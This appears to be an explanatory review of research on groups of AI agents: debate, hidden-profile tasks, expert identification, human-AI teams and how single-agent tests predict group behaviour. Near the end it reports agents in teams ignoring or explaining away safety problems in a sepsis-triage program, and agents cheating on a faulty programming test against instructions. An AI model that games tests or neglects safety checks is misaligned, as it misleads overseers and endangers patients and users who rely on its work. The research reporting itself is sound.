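A group reaches a level only if it beats that standard and every lower one by a statistically significant margin.

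A group of agents can face a much higher standard when it is compared with separate agents that generate the same total number of tokens. In one test, four agents that debated for two rounds generated as many tokens as 8.8 separate agents, so they had to beat a vote among about nine agents rather than four.

Reaching level 3 is good evidence that interaction helped, because no way of choosing among separate answers can beat pass@n. But pass@n counts a right answer from any of the separate agents, even one that a user might not recognise as right, so a group at level 2 may still be the best option in practice.

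### When every agent sees the same question

Interaction added little when every member had the whole question. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, four copies of the model Qwen3.8-27B scored 90% after a debate and 91% when they shared a message board. Neither score was significantly better than one agent's, so neither group reached even level 1. When agents worked separately for the same cost, at least one of them got the right answer on 95% of the questions. In one example of interaction, confident members outvoted the only one with the right answer.

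He and colleagues also tried three published methods of organising agents, using a smaller model. None beat the vote on any of six tests, which covered science, long documents, web research, programming and mathematics. This is probably because agents learn little from each other's messages when they already have the same material. Results improved when a larger model reviewed the answers and picked one, but that adds a more capable member to the group.

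### When the information is split

Groups have much more to gain in hidden profiles, where the facts that point to the right answer are split among the members. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks. In one, four agents choose between three places of refuge. They all know that a mudslide has blocked the trails to the hill. Only one agent knows that the river level is just below the bridge to West City, and only one other agent knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Together, these two facts rule out the bridge.

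Across 15 models, groups averaged 30.1% after discussion, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7%. The researchers also tested people on three of the tasks. Human groups scored 39%, compared with 60% for people who had all the facts. Groups of GPT-4.1 agents scored 23%, compared with 73% for single agents with all the facts. Splitting the facts seems to have hurt the agents more, though three tasks are too few for a firm comparison.

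The agents failed mainly because they didn't share what they knew. On a set of 18 tasks, groups of GPT-4.1 agents were right 3.7% of the time. When each agent had to state all its facts in its first message, accuracy rose to 92.6%, so the agents could reason from the facts once they had them. Accuracy reached 80% under a milder rule, in which each agent shared one or two relevant facts and a reason why the current favourite might be wrong.

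He and colleagues gave the same benchmark to four copies of Qwen3.8-27B:

| What the four agents did | Accuracy | Cost, in separate agents | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared a message board | 37% | 8.6 | 2 |
| Debated for two rounds | 69% | 8.8 | 2 |
| Debated for three rounds, knowing that the facts were split | 84% | 11.1 | 3 |
| Passed on only their own facts | 96% | 6.2 | 3 |

The last method was the most accurate and used the fewest resources. With the same resources, at least one separate agent gave the right answer on only about 65% of problems (pass@n), so the group found many right answers that no separate agent gave. The debaters mostly exchanged conclusions based on partial facts, which often misled the others.

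However, the separate agents were at a disadvantage by design, since each lacked most of the decisive facts. A single agent with all the facts and the same budget scored 94%, almost as much as the best group, so there is little need for a group when one agent can be given all the facts.

A group is more useful when there is too much material for any one agent to read. He et al. tested this with DocSweep, a task whose answer is spread over many documents. When three agents divided the reading and a fourth combined their findings, the group scored 93%, while pass@n was about 17%. When the agents organised themselves, they opened many of the same documents and scored 20%. The members were copies of the same model in both cases, so the difference came from how they worked together.

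### The cost of organising

Agents can sometimes develop a useful division of labour by themselves, but it may be expensive. In another HiddenBench experiment, each of four agents could read only one message but could give that allowance to another agent. In about a third of the runs with Qwen3.8-27B, one agent collected enough allowances to read every fact. Allowing these transfers raised accuracy from 50% to 68%.

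But a self-organised group used as many tokens as 21 separate agents, about two thirds of them on negotiating and waiting, and stayed at level 2. When the researchers chose the reader in advance, the group scored 86% and reached level 3, using as many tokens as 11 separate agents. Four of the five other models never produced such a reader, and the fifth rarely did.

Training can also improve a group without improving its members. In one study, He and colleagues trained a smaller model on messages from its own group discussions. After the first round, the agents were no more accurate alone, but the group's accuracy rose by 18 percentage points on tasks that the members could solve alone.

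The way training rewards each agent also affects the group's performance. In a task where four agents searched documents for contradictions, 33% of the contradictions that an untrained group reported were real. Rewarding every agent for the team's score lowered this share to 15%, because agents reported more and more doubtful cases. Rewarding each agent by its Shapley value, which counted false reports against the agent that made them, raised the share to 58%.

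### Finding the expert and using the expert

A group may do worse than its best member because nobody knows who that is, or because the others don't follow that member's advice. Pappu and colleagues separated these explanations by telling some teams who the expert was. If a team does better when told, it had trouble identifying the expert, and if it still does worse than the expert, it is failing to use what the expert knows.

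The first experiments used ranking tasks from psychology, such as ordering items by their importance for survival on the moon. One of the team's four agents received the expert reasoning behind the correct ranking. The table shows how much larger the team's error was than that agent's.

| Task | Team not told who the expert was | Team told |
|---|---|---|
| Survival on the moon | 79% larger | 82% larger |
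| Survival at sea | 56% larger | 59% larger |
| Choosing a student president | 99% larger | 74% larger |

The main problem in the survival tasks was compromise, not identifying the expert. The other agents tended to propose a ranking between the expert's and their own. In one discussion, the expert explained why a heating unit should not move up the list, and another agent suggested moving it up part of the way. Teams that compromised more tended to do worse, and larger teams made larger errors. But a saboteur that argued for the worst possible ranking did little damage. These teams used small models from 2024, so newer models may behave differently.

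Pappu and colleagues then tested teams of four stronger models on 100 questions from each of five academic benchmarks. In these tests, the "expert" on each question was whichever model did best on it.

| Benchmark | Team not told | Team told | Best single model | At least one model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86% | 86% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 76% | 83% | 78% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 51% | 60% | 52% | 62.3% |
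| Humanity's Last Exam | 28% | 36% | 29% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 63% | 75% | 73.5% | 79% |

The paper reports losses of 6.3% to 41.1%, which compare the first column with the last. These losses are for teams that were not told who the expert was, although the abstract implies that they were. Teams that were told beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks.

That success depended on a hint that nobody could give in practice, because giving it required knowing which model did best on each question. Without the hint, the teams scored below the best single model on all five benchmarks. On four of them the gap was at most two points, which could easily be chance with 100 questions.

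On GPQA Diamond, SimpleQA and MATH-500, telling teams who their expert was closed more than half of the gap to the table's last column. Finding the expert was therefore the larger problem on these benchmarks, which complicates the paper's conclusion that teams mainly fail to use expertise.

### Copies, different models and specialists

Discussion may help more if the members are different models. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) formed groups of three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each model answered alone, then the three exchanged very short messages until they agreed. Their tasks included estimating the number of discs in a jar, rating scientific papers and forecasting the 2026 football World Cup.

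The agreed answers were more accurate than the average of the three original answers. For the jars, discussion reduced the average squared error (on a logarithmic scale) by about 16%. But discussion among three copies of one model didn't significantly improve accuracy on either the jars or the papers. The copies followed the same procedure, so the extra computation alone can't explain why the mixed groups improved.

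These comparisons show only that discussion gave more accurate answers than averaging. In three of the four kinds of task, the best single model's answers were more accurate than those the mixed group agreed on. Google's model was best at the jar and World Cup tasks, and Anthropic's was best at rating papers. A user who didn't know in advance which model would be best might still prefer the group.

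A group can easily achieve more than any of its members if they can do different things. *Organizational principles enable collective intelligence in embodied AI* (Ji, Hyun and Chen, 2026) simulated wildfires with up to 50 agents acting as firefighters, bulldozers, drones and helicopters. No agent could complete the more complex missions alone. A drone, for example, can find a fire but can't put it out.

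The more useful question in that setting is how to organise the team. Ji and colleagues used one kind of manager for work that agents can do at the same time, such as searching different areas, and another for work that must happen in order, such as finding a fire before flying a crew to it. Teams with hierarchies that people designed this way scored 64% higher on average than teams using four earlier methods. Teams built on larger language models did not always do better.

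### Can a group be coordinated without doing better?

A group's results can't show whether its members are adapting to one another. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) introduces a test for this that uses a guessing game. Ten agents each choose a number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't talk, and after each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react the same way, the total keeps jumping above and below the target.

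The test looks for information that exists only in the combination of several agents' behaviour. If you toss two coins, neither coin alone tells you whether they match, but the two together do. Information theorists call this synergy, which is different from a group beating its average or best member. One of Riedl's measures is

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁).

Vₜ is how far the group's total is from the target in round t, and Xₖ,ₜ is agent k's guess, measured against an equal share of the target. I(A; B) is how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. S is positive if knowing the group's error reduces uncertainty about the next round's error by more than the sum of the reductions from knowing each agent's guess separately.

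Riedl ran 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in three versions of the game. In the first, agents had only the rules. In the second, they also had an invented personality, and in the third, they had both a personality and an instruction to think about what the others might do. On this measure, groups in all three versions showed signs of synergy. Only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the test at the 5% level, no more than expected by chance, so the evidence comes from pooling many groups.

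Groups with the extra instruction were the most coordinated, and their members settled into more distinct roles. But these groups did not succeed significantly more often than the others. Riedl does not claim that the groups outperformed a single agent, which could find the target by halving the remaining range each round. Each extra member also lowered a group's odds of success by about 8%.

### Two million agents and very few replies

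On MoltBook, a social media platform for AI agents, the main problem was that agents rarely responded. Li and colleagues posted 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam there, and 98.4% got no comment. Only 0.19% got a comment with the right answer. Working alone, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, two models that commonly power the platform's agents, scored 7.0% and 15.7%.

The platform's score is the product of two very different numbers:

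0.19% ≈ 1.6% (questions with a comment) × 11.4% (share of those with a correct comment)

Only the second number is a useful indication of ability. It represents 4 of the 35 questions that got comments, while the two models working alone answered 5 and 7 of the same 35. The difference is too small to show that agents on MoltBook are worse at such questions. There is also no sign that discussion helped them, since the threads as a whole reached the right answer on only 3 questions, and about three quarters of the comments were superficial or irrelevant.

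Li and colleagues also posted 103 school arithmetic problems with the necessary facts spread across several comments. The platform's own agents did not reply to 93 of them. They made 12 attempts at the other 10, and 11 were correct, though agents that would have failed may have been less likely to try.

### People working with AI

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published an analysis of 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and combinations of the two. On average, the combinations did better than people alone but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Compared with that better performer, combinations tended to do worse at making decisions and better at creating something. They also did better when people outperformed the AI, and worse when the AI outperformed people.

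One possible reason is that people who are worse than an AI system at a task also have trouble judging when to overrule it. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so their average is weak evidence about current AI. But if the pattern still holds, adding a person will lower the score on more tasks as AI improves.

In a 2025 field experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble developed product ideas, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. People working alone with AI did about as well as pairs without it, so AI can provide some of the benefit of a colleague. But the experiment did not test the AI alone, so it can't show how much the people added.

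People can also help a mixed group by choosing differently from the agents. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), people and agents chose between roads that became slower as more travellers used them. After everyone received the same warning, agents kept avoiding a road even though it was less crowded. Of the 240 people, 129 had an average trip of under 60 minutes, but no agent did. Mixed groups did better overall than groups of only agents, but when most of the group were agents, the agents did worse than the people.

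### Does a test of one agent predict what a group will do?

Developers usually test a model by running one agent at a time. Even if such a test measures the agent perfectly, it can miss what matters in a group.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports an experiment in which groups of nine agents chose between services with limited capacity. Each agent had a random number in its instructions. In some groups all the numbers were the same, and in others they were different. The researchers used the same set of instructions in both conditions and changed only which agents were grouped together. In two models, agents chose each service at nearly the same rate in both conditions, but groups with different numbers used the capacity much better.

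An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose service A can handle three requests and service B six, and nine agents each send one request, choosing A a third of the time and B otherwise. If the agents choose independently, an average of 7.9 requests are served. If they all make the same choice, the average is only 5. A test of one agent would give the same result in both cases.

#### When agents share responsibility

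In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both requirements on the 100 test patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Catching 95% of the cases meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each, and sending the other 73 home cost $500 each, for an average of $1,445.

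The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all copies of the same model.

| Model | Sepsis cases caught by the team's program, compared with the single agent's |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | about 5 percentage points fewer |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 1 point fewer |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 points fewer |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 points fewer |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 points fewer |

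The teams' programs also saved money, so the table shows which goal the teams sacrificed, not that they were worse at programming. Testing a single agent would have been a fairly good guide to what teams of the first two models would do, but a very misleading one for the other three. Testing a team on one task isn't enough either, because Mythos Preview had the largest gap of the five models on this task and the smallest on another.

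Much of the gap came from agents leaving safety to one another. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the finished program was safe and more likely to ignore or explain away problems they found. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole program's safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements.

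#### When each agent works for a different person

Agents may also have different goals. Paliskara and colleagues compared teams in which each person had their own agent with a single agent that served several people. In one setting, these people were researchers who shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. The score was the value of the completed jobs as a percentage of the highest value possible.

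| | One agent for everyone | Team that could exchange messages | Team that could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

The individual requests were well within the models' abilities, but larger teams had more members that did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of agents took some action in teams of four, compared with 10% in teams of sixteen.

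The single agent does not count as the team's "best member", because it saw everyone's requests and could weigh them against one another, while each team member started with only its own user's request. Adding a leader with no jobs of its own helped at every team size.

Communication did not always help. In a simulated clinic, agents had to find appointments for urgent patients on a full calendar. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents, all with access to shared patient notes, succeeded 81% of the time without direct messages and 70% with them. More specific instructions, such as not to send urgent patients elsewhere, raised the score of teams with messages to 95%, compared with 84% for a single agent without those instructions.

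#### When teams get different instructions

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied cheating on programming problems where one of the tests was faulty. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, but an agent could honestly submit correct code that failed it or report the fault. Among agents working alone, 7% broke the rule, compared with 33% of agents in teams in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work.

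Vaid traced the cheating to one sentence in the team instructions rather than to being in a team. The sentence told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents got the same sentence, 30 out of 68 cheated. Comparisons between individuals and teams can therefore be misleading if their instructions differ even slightly.

#### Testing how an agent responds to others

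Tests of single agents may predict more about a group if they measure how an agent reacts to other agents' messages. In *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, Fukushima (2026) asked a small language model 31,824 questions about whether a claim was true, varying how many messages supported each side. Fukushima used the answers to calculate how a group of 32 such agents should behave. By this calculation, the group would never settle on the wrong answer if each agent read messages from fewer than about 6.4 of the other 31 on average.

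Contrary to the prediction, the group ended up right in only 28 to 45% of runs, even when 75% of the agents started out right. The prediction failed because the wording of a claim made agents lean toward one answer before they had read any messages, and the claims in the group experiment had a different lean from those used for the prediction. When Fukushima measured each claim's lean, the same calculation reproduced the results. For a second model, predictions based on such measurements matched the group's behaviour in 15 of 16 conditions.
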